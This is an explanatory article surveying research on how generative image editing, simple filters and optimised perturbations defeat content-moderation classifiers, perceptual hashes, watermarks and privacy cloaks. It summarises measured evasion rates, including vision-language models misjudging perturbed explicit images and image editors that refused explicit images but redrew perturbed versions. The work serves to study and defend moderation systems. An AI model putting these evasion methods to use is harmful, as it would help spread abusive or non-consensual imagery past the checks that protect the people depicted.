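# Generative image editing as a threat to content moderation and identity protection

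## What do moderation systems and privacy tools look for in an image, and how do generative editors alter it?

Generative image editing uses an AI model to change an existing picture, usually by following a written instruction. A conventional photo program alters some of the original pixels, whereas a generative editor builds a new picture that resembles the original except in the parts it was instructed to change.

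By late 2026 such editors are ordinary consumer software. Some are hosted, so the company running the model can refuse a request. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (Willison, 2026) relays OpenAI's description of its September release as better at preserving the subjects of a user's reference photos. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the model and run it without going through a company. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters that makes an image in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

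Platforms screen uploaded images for particular cues, and the privacy tools people use to protect their own photos rely on different ones. An editor that rebuilds a picture can remove or change any of these cues, sometimes as a side effect of an innocent edit. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and how to test for it.

### What a platform checks

Suppose someone uploads a photo of a woman at a market stall. Platforms differ in which checks they run and in what order, but most large ones run some version of the following.

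Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image, and compares it with the fingerprints of banned images. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), distinguishes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image, so it also finds near-copies. Platforms keep their own lists of hashes and also use shared ones, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) list for child sexual abuse material. The market photo is new, so it matches nothing on these lists.

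A safety classifier labels an image as allowed or as breaking a rule, such as one on nudity or violence, even if the image is not on any list. Classifiers also make mistakes. TSPA mentions that Facebook's software mistook pictures of onions for naked body parts. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) examines three classifiers that companies sell as a service. OpenAI's returns a yes-or-no flag with a score for each category, while Google's rates five categories on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses the model's prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer.

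The platform may also check where the picture came from. Some software attaches metadata, which is information that travels with the file, and can use an industry standard called C2PA Content Credentials to record that AI made or changed the image. Metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is embedded in the pixels. TikTok (2026) reads Content Credentials and announced in March that it would add invisible watermarks, because labels can disappear when people edit a file elsewhere or upload it again. Many watermark detectors extract a hidden string of bits and count how many match the expected string. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, counted an image as watermarked if at least 23 of 32 bits matched, which happens by chance in about one in a hundred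 unmarked images.

A synthetic-image detector can assess from the pixels whether AI was used to create or edit an image, even if the file has no metadata or watermark. Pinterest's *Introducing Gen AI Labels* (2025) describes such classifiers, which run alongside a metadata check, and an appeals system for creators who think a label is wrong.

Human review is the last step. Meta's *How review teams work* describes reviewers working through queues of posts, including cases where the context matters more than the pixels. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* treats some human review as necessary even where platforms rely mainly on hashing and classifiers. People are likely to make a smaller share of decisions in future, though. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a move to AI-first enforcement wherever the new systems outperform the old ones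 in testing, with people still making high-impact decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. A reviewer would probably notice many edits that fool software, but a photo that passes the automated checks may reach a reviewer only if another user reports it.

### What a person can do to a photo

The woman at the stall can protect the picture before anyone posts it by adding a protective perturbation, or cloak, a small and hard-to-see change to the pixels that makes AI models fail when they process the photo. Familiar examples are PhotoGuard, which protects against editing, and Glaze, which protects against the copying of an artist's style. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, counted more than 30 papers on perturbation-based image protection in leading venues since 2024. A cloak works only if its pattern survives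 any changes to the file and the attacker's model reacts to it much as the model used to compute it did.

She can also blur her face, which works only if the blur destroys enough detail that neither a viewer nor a face-recognition system can identify her. Or she can replace her face with an invented one. The new face must carry no usable trace of the old, and nothing else in the frame, such as her clothes or the name on the stall, should identify her.

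All three share a weakness that Pleimling and colleagues point out for cloaks, which is that the owner gets only one chance to protect an image. A platform can retrain its classifier and rescan old uploads, but the owner cannot recall a copy that a stranger has saved, and the editors available to that stranger keep improving.

### How a generative editor rebuilds a picture

Most current editors work on a compressed version of an image rather than directly on its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the usual design, in which an encoder shrinks the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. If the encoder divides height and width by 8 and keeps 16 numbers at each position, the count given in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a 512 × 512 colour image goes from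 786,432 numbers to 65,536, a twelfth as many. Designers train the encoder and decoder to produce an image that looks right to a person, not to reproduce every pixel exactly.

The generative part is a diffusion model, which learns to undo noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) gives a formula that jumps straight to any noise level t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·η

Here x is the clean image or its latent code, η is random Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At ᾱ_t = 0.81 the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus about 0.44 times the noise. The model is trained on many such mixtures to estimate x. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Newer models such as FLUX.1 mix image and noise along a straight line, (1−t)·x + t·η, but the principle is the same.

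Denoising can start from a partly noised image instead of pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) added a moderate amount of noise to a rough picture, such as a few coloured strokes, and ran the denoiser from there to produce a realistic scene with the same layout. Adding more noise made the result more realistic but less faithful to the original picture. Image tools now offer this choice as a strength setting between 0, which adds no noise, and 1, which erases the source completely.

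Regeneration follows the same procedure without trying to change what the picture shows. Zhao and colleagues describe the steps as encoding the image, adding noise to the latent code, denoising it, and decoding it. Regenerating the market photo produces an image that still shows a woman at a market stall but is made of new pixels.

Most instruction-following editors now use a different method. *FLUX.1 Kontext* encodes the source photo as a sequence of tokens, which are small blocks of latent numbers, and appends them to the tokens of the image being generated. A position label distinguishes the two sets. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) describes the general design, in which the model receives tokens for the instruction, the source and the target, and only the target tokens start as noise and change from step to step. At each step the model uses attention, a weighted lookup across all the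 tokens, to draw information from the source. The computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. In an example from *Latent Fusion* (2026), adding the source doubles a 10,880-token sequence to 21,760 tokens, which roughly quadruples that computation. *Latent Fusion* instead stacks each source token onto the matching target token, which keeps the sequence the same length. In both designs the model receives the source without any added noise.

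### Why the woman survives and the watermark may not

An image loses some detail before any editing, when an autoencoder (a paired encoder and decoder) compresses and reconstructs it. Batifol and colleagues passed 4,096 images through several autoencoders and compared the outputs with the originals. The FLUX autoencoder scored 31.1 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, a typical error of about 7 levels on the 0–255 scale. An older Stable Diffusion autoencoder scored 25.0, or about 14 levels. Protective perturbations, or cloaks, commonly change a pixel by 4 to 16 levels, so compression alone can disturb the pixels about as much as a cloak does, without bothering a viewer. The size of the disturbance does not determine whether a cloak works, however, because some cloaks target the encoder itself and take effect at this step.

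Noise then does more damage, and it does so unevenly. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, split images into components that run from coarse (large shapes, overall colour) to fine (edges, texture). For each component they compute a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ᾱ_t·C / (1−ᾱ_t)

C is the component's variance across images. In natural images, C is orders of magnitude larger for coarse components than for fine ones, while the noise is equally strong in all of them. At ᾱ_t = 0.5 the signal-to-noise ratio equals C, so the signal in a coarse component with C = 100 is a hundred times stronger than the noise, and the signal in a fine one with C = 0.01 is a hundred times weaker. The shape of the woman and the colour of the awning survive, but the model invents a plausible replacement for the weave of her sleeve. Any watermark stored in that fine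 detail is lost too. The same formula holds inside a latent code, although a component there no longer corresponds neatly to a pattern of pixels.

A watermark too faint to detect in any single pixel can still be easy to detect across many. Suppose a watermark shifts every pixel by 8 levels and someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 40. A detector that knows the pattern can add up the evidence over 10,000 pixels, where the mark stands 20 standard deviations clear of the noise (8 × √10,000 ÷ 40), leaving aside interference from the picture itself. Detection depends on the total size of the change compared with the noise. This is why the proof in Zhao and colleagues covers watermarks whose total distance from the original image stays within a limit, whatever detector the owner builds. Tree-Ring, a watermark that does not keep within such a limit and may shift the look of the picture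 instead, held up against their attack. Pleimling and colleagues likewise suggest that designers of cloaks try the coarse components.

Pleimling and colleagues found that, overall, larger and more advanced models removed protections more effectively, even though better autoencoders lose less of the image and so might be expected to preserve the protections. This suggests that the rebuilding step matters more than the compression. A model that has learned very well what clean photos look like will turn a slightly odd photo into a clean one.

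Some editors read the source as reference tokens and never add noise to it, so the noise argument does not apply to what they read. Their output is still new, because its tokens start as pure noise, and a watermark reappears only if the model happens to copy it. A cloak, however, can interfere throughout the edit, because the model reads the cloaked photo at every step. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) uses this with a perturbation that spreads the model's attention thinly over the whole source, so that it cannot pick out particular details. These editors may therefore be worse for watermarks than for cloaks, unless someone removes the cloak before editing.

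### Four aims and three techniques

People turn these properties to four different ends, and a result about one of them often says little about the others.

Someone may want to edit a harmful image so that automated moderation doesn't flag it. The edit must stop the hash from matching or lower the classifier's score, while leaving the message clear to people. Visible damage may be acceptable, since viewers can still understand a threat in a grainy image.

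Hiding an image's origin is more delicate. The edit targets the metadata, the watermark or the detector's verdict, and the content may be innocuous. Zhao and colleagues require that an image be comparable in quality to the unmarked original after its watermark is removed, because visible smudges would make a forged news photo unconvincing.

An attacker can undo a person's protection by stripping a cloak or recovering a hidden face, so Pleimling and colleagues judge an attack by whether the image can then be misused. When they tested UnGANable, a cloak against face manipulation, they checked whether the manipulation software could once again reconstruct the right person.

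When someone alters a real person's picture without consent, the resulting image is itself the harm, whether or not any cue is involved. Grebe and colleagues point out that current editors can take a person from a single photo and place them in a new scene, that people already use such images for harassment and blackmail, and that even a harmless instruction can do damage when applied to a particular person.

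Generative editing is also only one way to alter an image. An optimised pixel attack computes a tiny change that pushes one particular model towards a wrong answer. A protective perturbation uses the same method defensively. In both cases, a change tuned to one model may not work on another. Simple filters (blur, random noise, conversion to grey) aren't computed against a target model. Alecci and colleagues tested seven of them on three commercial moderation services and found that they sometimes reversed an "unsafe" verdict on all three. A generative edit goes further, since it can change what the picture shows as well as how the pixels encode it.

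### The basic measures

White-box access means having the model's weights, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. For a 512 × 512 colour image, a white-box attacker can work out how to adjust all 786,432 pixel values from one backward pass through the model. A black-box attacker who tested the values one at a time would need 786,432 queries to learn the same thing, more than the roughly 600,000 that Alecci and colleagues used in their whole study. Better query methods need far fewer. A black-box attacker can also compute the change on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which is when a perturbation made using one model also works against another.

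The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one pixel value may change, written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Because ε limits only the largest change, two perturbations with the same ε can look quite different.

LPIPS passes two images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are, which tracks human judgement better than a pixel count. Identical images score 0. When Grebe and colleagues ran two older cloaks at ε = 32/255 on the same benchmark and editor, one scored 0.41 and the other 0.56. Because the same budget can produce different amounts of visible damage, they compare methods over a range of budgets and plot protection against damage.

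Attack success rate is the share of initially correct decisions that an attack changes. Alecci and colleagues calculate it as the fraction of images flagged before alteration that the service accepts afterward. If a service flags 900 of 1,000 harmful images and an attack gets 90 of those through, the rate is 10%. The 100 images it missed at the start are not counted, so a poor classifier can look robust. A service that flags only 500 and misses 25 of those after the attack has a rate of 5%, but it catches 475 attacked images, compared with 810 for the first service. In the study, converting images to grey succeeded on 1.12% of flagged images for Google's service and 4.17% for OpenAI's. For image filters of adjustable intensity, Alecci and colleagues also required a minimum similarity to the original, because an unrecognizable image would pass any moderation system without showing that the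 attack works.

Protections are measured by the edit success rate, the share of attempted edits that do what the user asked and keep the subject recognisable. On 150 requests to place a subject in a new scene, an AI judge counted 125 successes by the open-weight editor FLUX.2 with unprotected photos and 9 with photos protected by VETO's cloak at ε = 4/255. Human raters counted 133 and 11. The photo owner in this test had white-box access to FLUX.2. Outputs with visible flaws that make them unconvincing also count as failures, so some failed edits may still show a person whom her friends would recognise.

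## Can an edited image pass a safety classifier and still be harmful?

It often can. Several research teams have edited images that a safety classifier had flagged and got them accepted, with the nudity or violence still plain to a viewer. Their reported success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how each team set up its test, especially how much it let the image change and whether the attacker could retry after a failure.

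### How a classifier turns an image into a decision

Many classifiers have two parts, which Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, describe. A feature extractor such as CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A much smaller component, the head, turns the embedding into a score. A common form of the calculation is

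s = σ(w·z + b)

where z is the embedding, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The platform flags the image if s reaches a threshold. If w·z + b comes to 1.5, the score is 0.82, and a threshold of 0.5 catches the image. If some change to the picture lowers the sum by 2.4, the score drops to 0.29 and the image passes.

Newer services may use a large general-purpose model to classify images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the company's free moderation service, omni-moderation, as based on GPT-4o, with scores calibrated to reflect how likely an image is to belong in a category. These scores still have to be compared with a threshold. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets its default at 50 out of 100 and advises customers to choose their own.

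Changes that people overlook can substantially lower a classifier's weighted sum because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a classifier takes in all 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 colour image, scaled from 0 to 1, and gives each a weight of 0.0003, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every value by 0.01, about two and a half levels out of 255, in the direction that lowers the sum. Together, these changes lower it by 786,432 × 0.01 × 0.0003, or about 2.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.003.

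Qu and colleagues applied both kinds of change, with a limit of 0.01, to images that the classifiers had judged correctly. Five conventional classifiers still judged at least 99.9% of the images correctly after random noise was added, but no more than 0.3% after the strongest white-box attack. Two vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words, did better under the same attack, judging 47% to 71% correctly.

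Generative editing can also move the embedding without any such calculation, and the head may then misjudge the image because it learned from particular kinds of picture. Qu and colleagues took 40 real photos that classifiers trained on real photos had correctly flagged as sexual or violent. They used Stable Diffusion to restyle each one as artwork to different degrees, and also tried changing the layout. After they discarded cases where the content had changed, 17 photos and 153 variants remained. The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the restyling became stronger. The sample is small, and the loss of more than half the photos suggests that restyling often alters what a picture shows.

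### Simple filters against three commercial services

Alecci and colleagues tested seven simple image transformations, none of which uses a generative model, on OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google's SafeSearch. They compared the services on 1,000 pornographic images because all three cover that kind of content. For the three transformations with no adjustable strength, success rates among the images each service had first flagged ranged from 0.81% for one transformation against Google to 43.97% for another against Amazon.

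The transformation that worked well against Amazon got only 6.29% of flagged images past Google and 8.11% past OpenAI. The table shows these rates as counts. Its last column is based on the assumption that a service that missed the original image would also miss the altered version.

| Service | Flagged before the change, of 1,000 | Accepted after it | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 423 | 539 |
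| Google SafeSearch | 985 | 62 | 923 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 74 | 838 |

Amazon's service caught more of the unaltered images than OpenAI's did but far fewer of the altered ones, so accuracy on ordinary uploads is a poor guide to how well a service catches altered images. The figures also depend on the thresholds Alecci and colleagues chose. They counted an Amazon result as unsafe if the service returned any label, and a Google result as unsafe if the service rated a category likely or very likely. A platform with a stricter setting would get different numbers.

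The other four transformations have adjustable strength. At high enough strength, two of them got more than 99% of flagged images past OpenAI, but with no limit on how much the images changed. In their main comparison, Alecci and colleagues set such a limit using MS-SSIM, which measures how much of an image's structure survives a change and gives identical images a score of 1. For each image, they kept the strongest version that still scored above a chosen minimum. With a fairly loose minimum of 0.6, the most effective filter got 46% of flagged images past Amazon, 32% past Google and 30% past OpenAI. They did not apply this limit to the three fixed transformations.

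Alecci and colleagues reasonably use the service's own first decision as the baseline. Labels in public datasets contain mistakes, and each company has its own policy, so comparing a service with itself isolates the effect of the change. However, the success rate ignores what the service missed at the start, and it counts an attack as successful when the service wrongly flags a harmless image and then passes the edited version. This hardly matters for the pornographic images, because all three services flagged more than 90% of them. It matters more for the other two datasets, which were tried only on OpenAI's service. That service flagged 704 of 3,010 images from UnsafeBench, a set of real and AI-generated pictures that Qu and colleagues collected, and 1,337 of 11,605 from a set of hateful memes. OpenAI's documentation lists hate as a category for text only, so the flagged memes probably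 contained something sexual or violent. The 14% to 21% success rates for fixed transformations on the memes are therefore weak evidence about hate speech.

### Repeated tries, new surroundings and false perception

*RedEdit*, from June 2026, uses ordinary photo edits to automate the trial and error a person might go through to get a picture past a filter. A vision-language model proposes edits suited to the image, and a planner chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores different sequences of edits, spends more effort on promising ones and backs out of dead ends. On UnsafeBench, 76.2% of unsafe images evaded detection after fewer than two edits on average, and the edited images retained 93.0% of their malicious meaning.

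That 76% could result from repeated attempts, even if the classifiers were no weaker than the ones Alecci and colleagues tested. An edit that works 30% of the time would succeed on 76% of images within four independent tries (1 − 0.7⁴). The average of fewer than two edits appears to describe the finished images, and a search can test many more candidates before producing them. A platform could slow this search by limiting uploads, but an attacker can also test edits elsewhere, for example on a public moderation service or a private account.

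In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 sexual and other unsafe images, varying the harmless settings and companions around the unsafe content. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The researchers call the cause a context shift. In the formula above, a busy, harmless background also contributes to the embedding and can outweigh the part that should raise the score.

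These miss rates come from images generated from scratch rather than edited photos. The classifier had no earlier version to flag, so the rates should not be compared with an attack success rate. Still, replacing a background is a common use of generative editors, so the weakness is likely to carry over to edited photos. Xie and colleagues then trained a language model on the failures to reword prompts for image generators, which made evasion up to six times as likely.

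The most complete evasion came from an optimised pixel attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used several public CLIP models to compute perturbations, with ε at 8/255, that moved an image's embedding close to that of a harmless picture. They relied on these perturbations also working on commercial systems. They started with 10 explicit images that two commercial nudity detectors had flagged with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4%, and perturbed each one towards ten harmless targets. Both detectors labelled all 100 results neutral, with average confidence above 90%.

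The perturbation changes how a vision-language model interprets an image, while people still see the original. Zhang and colleagues call this laundering because the model's verdict is accurate for the wrong picture, and its reputation for care makes the verdict persuasive. The attack was tested on only ten original images. Those with prominent text needed a much larger perturbation, and some perturbations were visible at high resolution. A photo's owner can also exploit the same weakness by perturbing a picture so that an editing service's own filter wrongly blocks edits to it.

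### Who decided that the images were still harmful?

Alecci and colleagues describe the altered images as still recognisable to people, but they did not ask people to judge them. MS-SSIM measures structural similarity, not harm. Whether a degraded image is still harmful depends on the kind of content. Strange colours may spoil a pornographic image for someone seeking pornography, but a woman whose former partner has posted her intimate photo is just as exposed if her friends can recognise her.

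In a manual check by Zhang and colleagues, three image-editing models that had refused to redraw explicit images accepted between 70% and 100% of the perturbed versions, depending on the model and the type of target, and the redrawn pictures kept the explicit content. This is good evidence that the harm survived, because the perturbation also leaves the input almost unchanged.

In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected or generated 1,700 images containing harmful text that is hard for a model to read, including some where a generative model had worked the words into a landscape. Three human annotators examined each image, and it stayed in the set only if at least two agreed on what the text was. The vision-language models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still classified between 84% and 99% of the images as safe. Li and colleagues calculated these rates over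 all 1,700 images and had no unaltered versions for comparison, so part of the failure may be ordinary difficulty with recognising harmful text.

For *RedEdit*, the answer depends mostly on the 93% figure. If it means that 93% of the evading images stayed harmful, then about 71% of the original images both passed the classifier and stayed harmful after editing. People do not agree perfectly on such questions. When Qu and colleagues labelled UnsafeBench images as safe, unsafe or impossible to tell, their agreement rate was 78%, even though they had a written policy and nobody had tried to disguise the images. A difference of a few points in "meaning retained" between two attacks is therefore probably too small to interpret.

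### What a lower detection rate costs at scale

Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful images (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and generous, since AWS's *Content moderation* advertises automatic flagging of "up to 95%" of unsafe content. The classifier then misses 5,000 harmful images and wrongly flags 99,900 harmless ones, which make up more than half of everything it flags.

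If editing cuts recall to 80% and everyone who uploads harmful material edits it first, the platform misses 20,000 harmful images, four times as many as before. If only a tenth of them edit it, average recall is 93.5% and the platform misses 6,500.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of the edited images whose scores have dropped below it, but it would also flag many harmless images with similar scores. Suppose that restoring recall to 95% raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The platform then catches 15,000 more harmful images and wrongly flags another 399,600 harmless ones, about 27 for each extra catch. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per image, checking the extra false alarms takes 3,330 hours, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts. If the platform deletes the images without review, hundreds of thousands of people lose an innocent post. These mistakes affect women more,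 because nudity classifiers wrongly flag ordinary pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with two defences. Telling one model to reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered attack success from 90.4% to 83.2% but raised the share of harmless images wrongly flagged from 1.5% to 4.2%. Retraining a smaller model on half of their images lowered attack success on the other half from 95.0% to 13.5% but raised the false positive rate from 1.6% to 8.2%. On the platform above, that second increase would add about 6.6 million false alarms. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model mostly learned the look of their test images, because its verdicts improved far more than its ability to read the hidden text.

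### What second checks and human reviewers recover

Alecci and colleagues recommend layered moderation, in which no single classifier decides. If two classifiers each miss 20% of edited images and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but false alarms nearly double, to about 199,700 in the example. However, classifiers that rely on similar features tend to fail on the same images, so the second adds false alarms and catches few extra edited images. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 perturbed images got past both detectors.

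Qu and colleagues tried flagging an image if any classifier in a group rated it unsafe. They scored each group by F1, which accounts for both missed unsafe images and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On their own test images, a pair of conventional classifiers scored 0.585 and all five together scored 0.607. A vision-language model they had retrained on UnsafeBench scored 0.844. It also stayed correct on 93% of images under the white-box attack that had defeated the conventional classifiers. This result is encouraging, but the attack could change each image only about a third as much as Zhang and colleagues allowed, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

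A platform could also save a slower, better model for the uncertain cases. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 per 1,000 images to use GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. At that price, checking all 100 million uploads would cost $2 million, while checking only the 179,900 images that the classifier flags at 80% recall would cost about $3,600. But checking only the flagged images would catch false alarms, not the 20,000 images the classifier missed.

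Human review can miss the same images when classifier scores decide what reviewers see. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide suggests using the flag as a first decision and the scores to send images to review queues. In one example from AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*, reviewers receive any image with a label that scores 75 or more, so an edit that lowers the score below 75 keeps the image out of the queue. Reviewing images just below the threshold would help catch edits that only slightly reduce the score, but the images that Zhang and colleagues perturbed were confidently classified as neutral and would not have reached reviewers that way either.

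Random sampling selects images for review regardless of their score. Another example in the AWS guide sends 5% of all results to reviewers. On the platform above, reviewers would see about 5 million unflagged images and find about 1,000 of the 20,000 that the classifier missed. User reports direct reviewers to likely violations far more efficiently, but they arrive only after someone has seen the image, and material shared in a private group that welcomes it may never be reported.

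## Does editing defeat systems that match images against a list of known ones?

Hash matching, unlike a safety classifier, can catch only copies of images that people have already identified as banned. Resizing and recompression rarely defeat it, but deliberate attacks sometimes do. Generative editors pose a different problem because they can produce new images that are not on the list.

### How PDQ reduces a picture to 256 bits

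Most of the research concerns three perceptual hashes. Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, mainly to find known child sexual abuse material, and keeps its workings confidential, although a copy has leaked. Apple built NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, to check photos being uploaded to iCloud, but dropped the plan after privacy advocates criticized it. PDQ is the easiest to examine because Facebook made it public in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019).

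The documentation for one implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), describes the steps. The software shrinks the picture, converts it to grey and averages it down to a 64 × 64 grid. A discrete cosine transform then describes the grid as a sum of wave-like patterns of light and dark, with a number for the strength of each. PDQ keeps the numbers for 256 broad patterns and drops those for the finer ones. It then writes a 1 for each number above their median and a 0 for each number below it.

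Suppose four of the numbers are 9, −4, 2 and −1, and the median is 0.5, so their bits are 1, 0, 1 and 0. If recompression changes the numbers to 8.8, −4.1, 2.1 and −0.9, the bits stay the same. Only bits whose numbers are close to the median are likely to flip.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the Hamming distance. Meta's reference documentation recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, used a limit of 30. The two limits almost always give the same result, because a normal PDQ hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros, and the distance between two such hashes is always even, so it can't be 31.

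The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 bits, because each bit is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and so matches half the time. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) compared about 50 million random pairs of photos and found an average distance of exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. A distance of 31 is almost 12 standard deviations below the average, so two unrelated pictures should practically never match by chance.

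### Recompression, a light edit and a new scene

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 photos in several ways and compared each altered version with its original. The table gives some of their PDQ results in bits.

| Comparison | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original and heavily recompressed copy | 2 | 2 |
| Original and small thumbnail | 18 | 7 |
| Original and copy with a small logo in the corner | 26 | 13 |
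| Two unrelated photos | 128 | 8 |

Recompression is an easy change for matching systems to handle. In a study of 225,887 images from police investigations, Dalins and colleagues found that 99.96% still matched after a change of file format.

A light edit may or may not prevent a match. The small logo leaves the average copy within the limit of 31, but the distances vary so much that probably more than a quarter of copies exceed it. When Dalins and colleagues added a large opaque logo, just over half of the images no longer matched. Changes to a picture's framing or orientation disrupt matching more because they shift the broad patterns across the whole grid. A platform can compute extra hashes for reoriented versions of a picture, but Dalins and colleagues calculated that it would also need a limit of nearly 60 to catch most reframed copies. That higher limit would produce more false matches.

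Neither team tested a generative editor, so the third case has to be inferred. PDQ uses only the broad shapes of a picture, which regeneration keeps, so a lightly regenerated copy would probably still match, even if it had lost its watermark. If an editor instead moves the woman from the market stall to a hotel room, the broad pattern of light and dark is new, and the distance from the original should be close to 128, as for any two unrelated photos.

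### How well the hashes withstand deliberate attacks

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving attackers unlimited tries and accepting badly damaged images. They ran black-box attacks on 100 photos, with at most 5,000 queries per photo. An attack counted as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash and kept visible damage under a set limit. The best attack succeeded on 1% of photos against PDQ, 28% against NeuralHash and 92% against PhotoDNA. Their overall conclusion of "notable robustness" therefore fits PDQ much better than PhotoDNA.

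Even for PDQ, the 1% success rate applies only when an attack must change 30% of the hash, or 77 bits. At Meta's recommended setting, changing 32 bits (12.5%) is enough to prevent a match. When Madden and colleagues required a change of only 10%, the best attack on PDQ succeeded 64% of the time, and at 20% it succeeded 10% of the time. The rate at Meta's setting lies between these two, probably nearer to 64%. A platform could reduce it to about 1% by raising its limit to 76 bits. But if it then compared 100 million uploads with a million listed images, it would get several thousand false matches by chance, even if the bits behaved like fair coin flips.

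The limit on queries also affects the results. Madden and colleagues report that an earlier team got 73% of images past PDQ at the same 30% requirement, using up to 8 million queries. A few thousand queries is a reasonable limit for someone who can only upload pictures to a platform and see the result, but less reasonable for PDQ, which anyone can run on their own computer. Madden and colleagues say slow hashing software restricted how many queries they could make.

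In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight deep hashes, which use neural networks. The white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average, compared with 20.6% for the black-box attacks. *Squint Hard Enough*, by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, explains that an attacker cannot directly calculate which pixel changes will change a PhotoDNA or PDQ hash. The attacker has to estimate the effect by trial.

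The studies therefore describe different attackers, and which attacker matters most depends on the hash. Researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple's devices, so the white-box results are the safer basis for judging it.

Loosening the match limit to counter evasion also increases false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured this in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* by hashing 202,599 celebrity portraits without trying to fool the hash function. At a strict PhotoDNA limit, one pair of different people matched, and 24.1% of the near-identical pictures failed to match. At a looser limit, there were 32 false pairs, and 17.8% of the near-identical pictures failed to match. Some of the near-identical pictures were separate shots in almost the same pose, so the miss rates for ordinary copies of one file should be lower.

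One false match among all pairs of 202,599 portraits is a rate of about one in 20 billion. A platform that checks 100 million uploads against a million listed images makes 100 trillion comparisons, which at that rate would produce about 5,000 false matches. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single false match and only on faces (the photos without people produced no false matches), but it is far below the 99,900 false alarms from the safety classifier in the earlier example.

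The harm from a false match depends on where the matching happens. On a platform's own servers, a reviewer can look at the picture and dismiss the match. Some governments have proposed client-side scanning, in which a phone checks pictures before encrypting them. A false match there can expose a private picture that the company would otherwise never have seen. Prokos and colleagues altered pictures to match the hashes of unrelated ones, and concluded that existing hashes are probably not robust enough for client-side scanning.

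### DualShield and the meaning of a guarantee

Sun and colleagues propose a defence called DualShield, which leaves the hashing method unchanged. Before publishing an image, the platform slightly changes its pixels so that later copies are harder to alter in ways that avoid a match. When someone uploads a picture, the software adds random noise to both the upload and the stored image and compares their hashes. It repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict.

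DualShield was tested on NeuralHash, DINOHash, HybridHash, SSCD, SimDINO, ViT2Hash, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, using photos and AI-generated images. On average, the success rate of white-box attacks fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of black-box attacks fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. These averages include C-PDQ, which no attack evaded under DualShield. However, C-PDQ would be useless as a filter because it matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, with or without DualShield. DualShield also made some hashes miss more copies that had undergone ordinary changes such as compression and cropping. SSCD missed 0.5% of these copies without DualShield and 23.6% with it.

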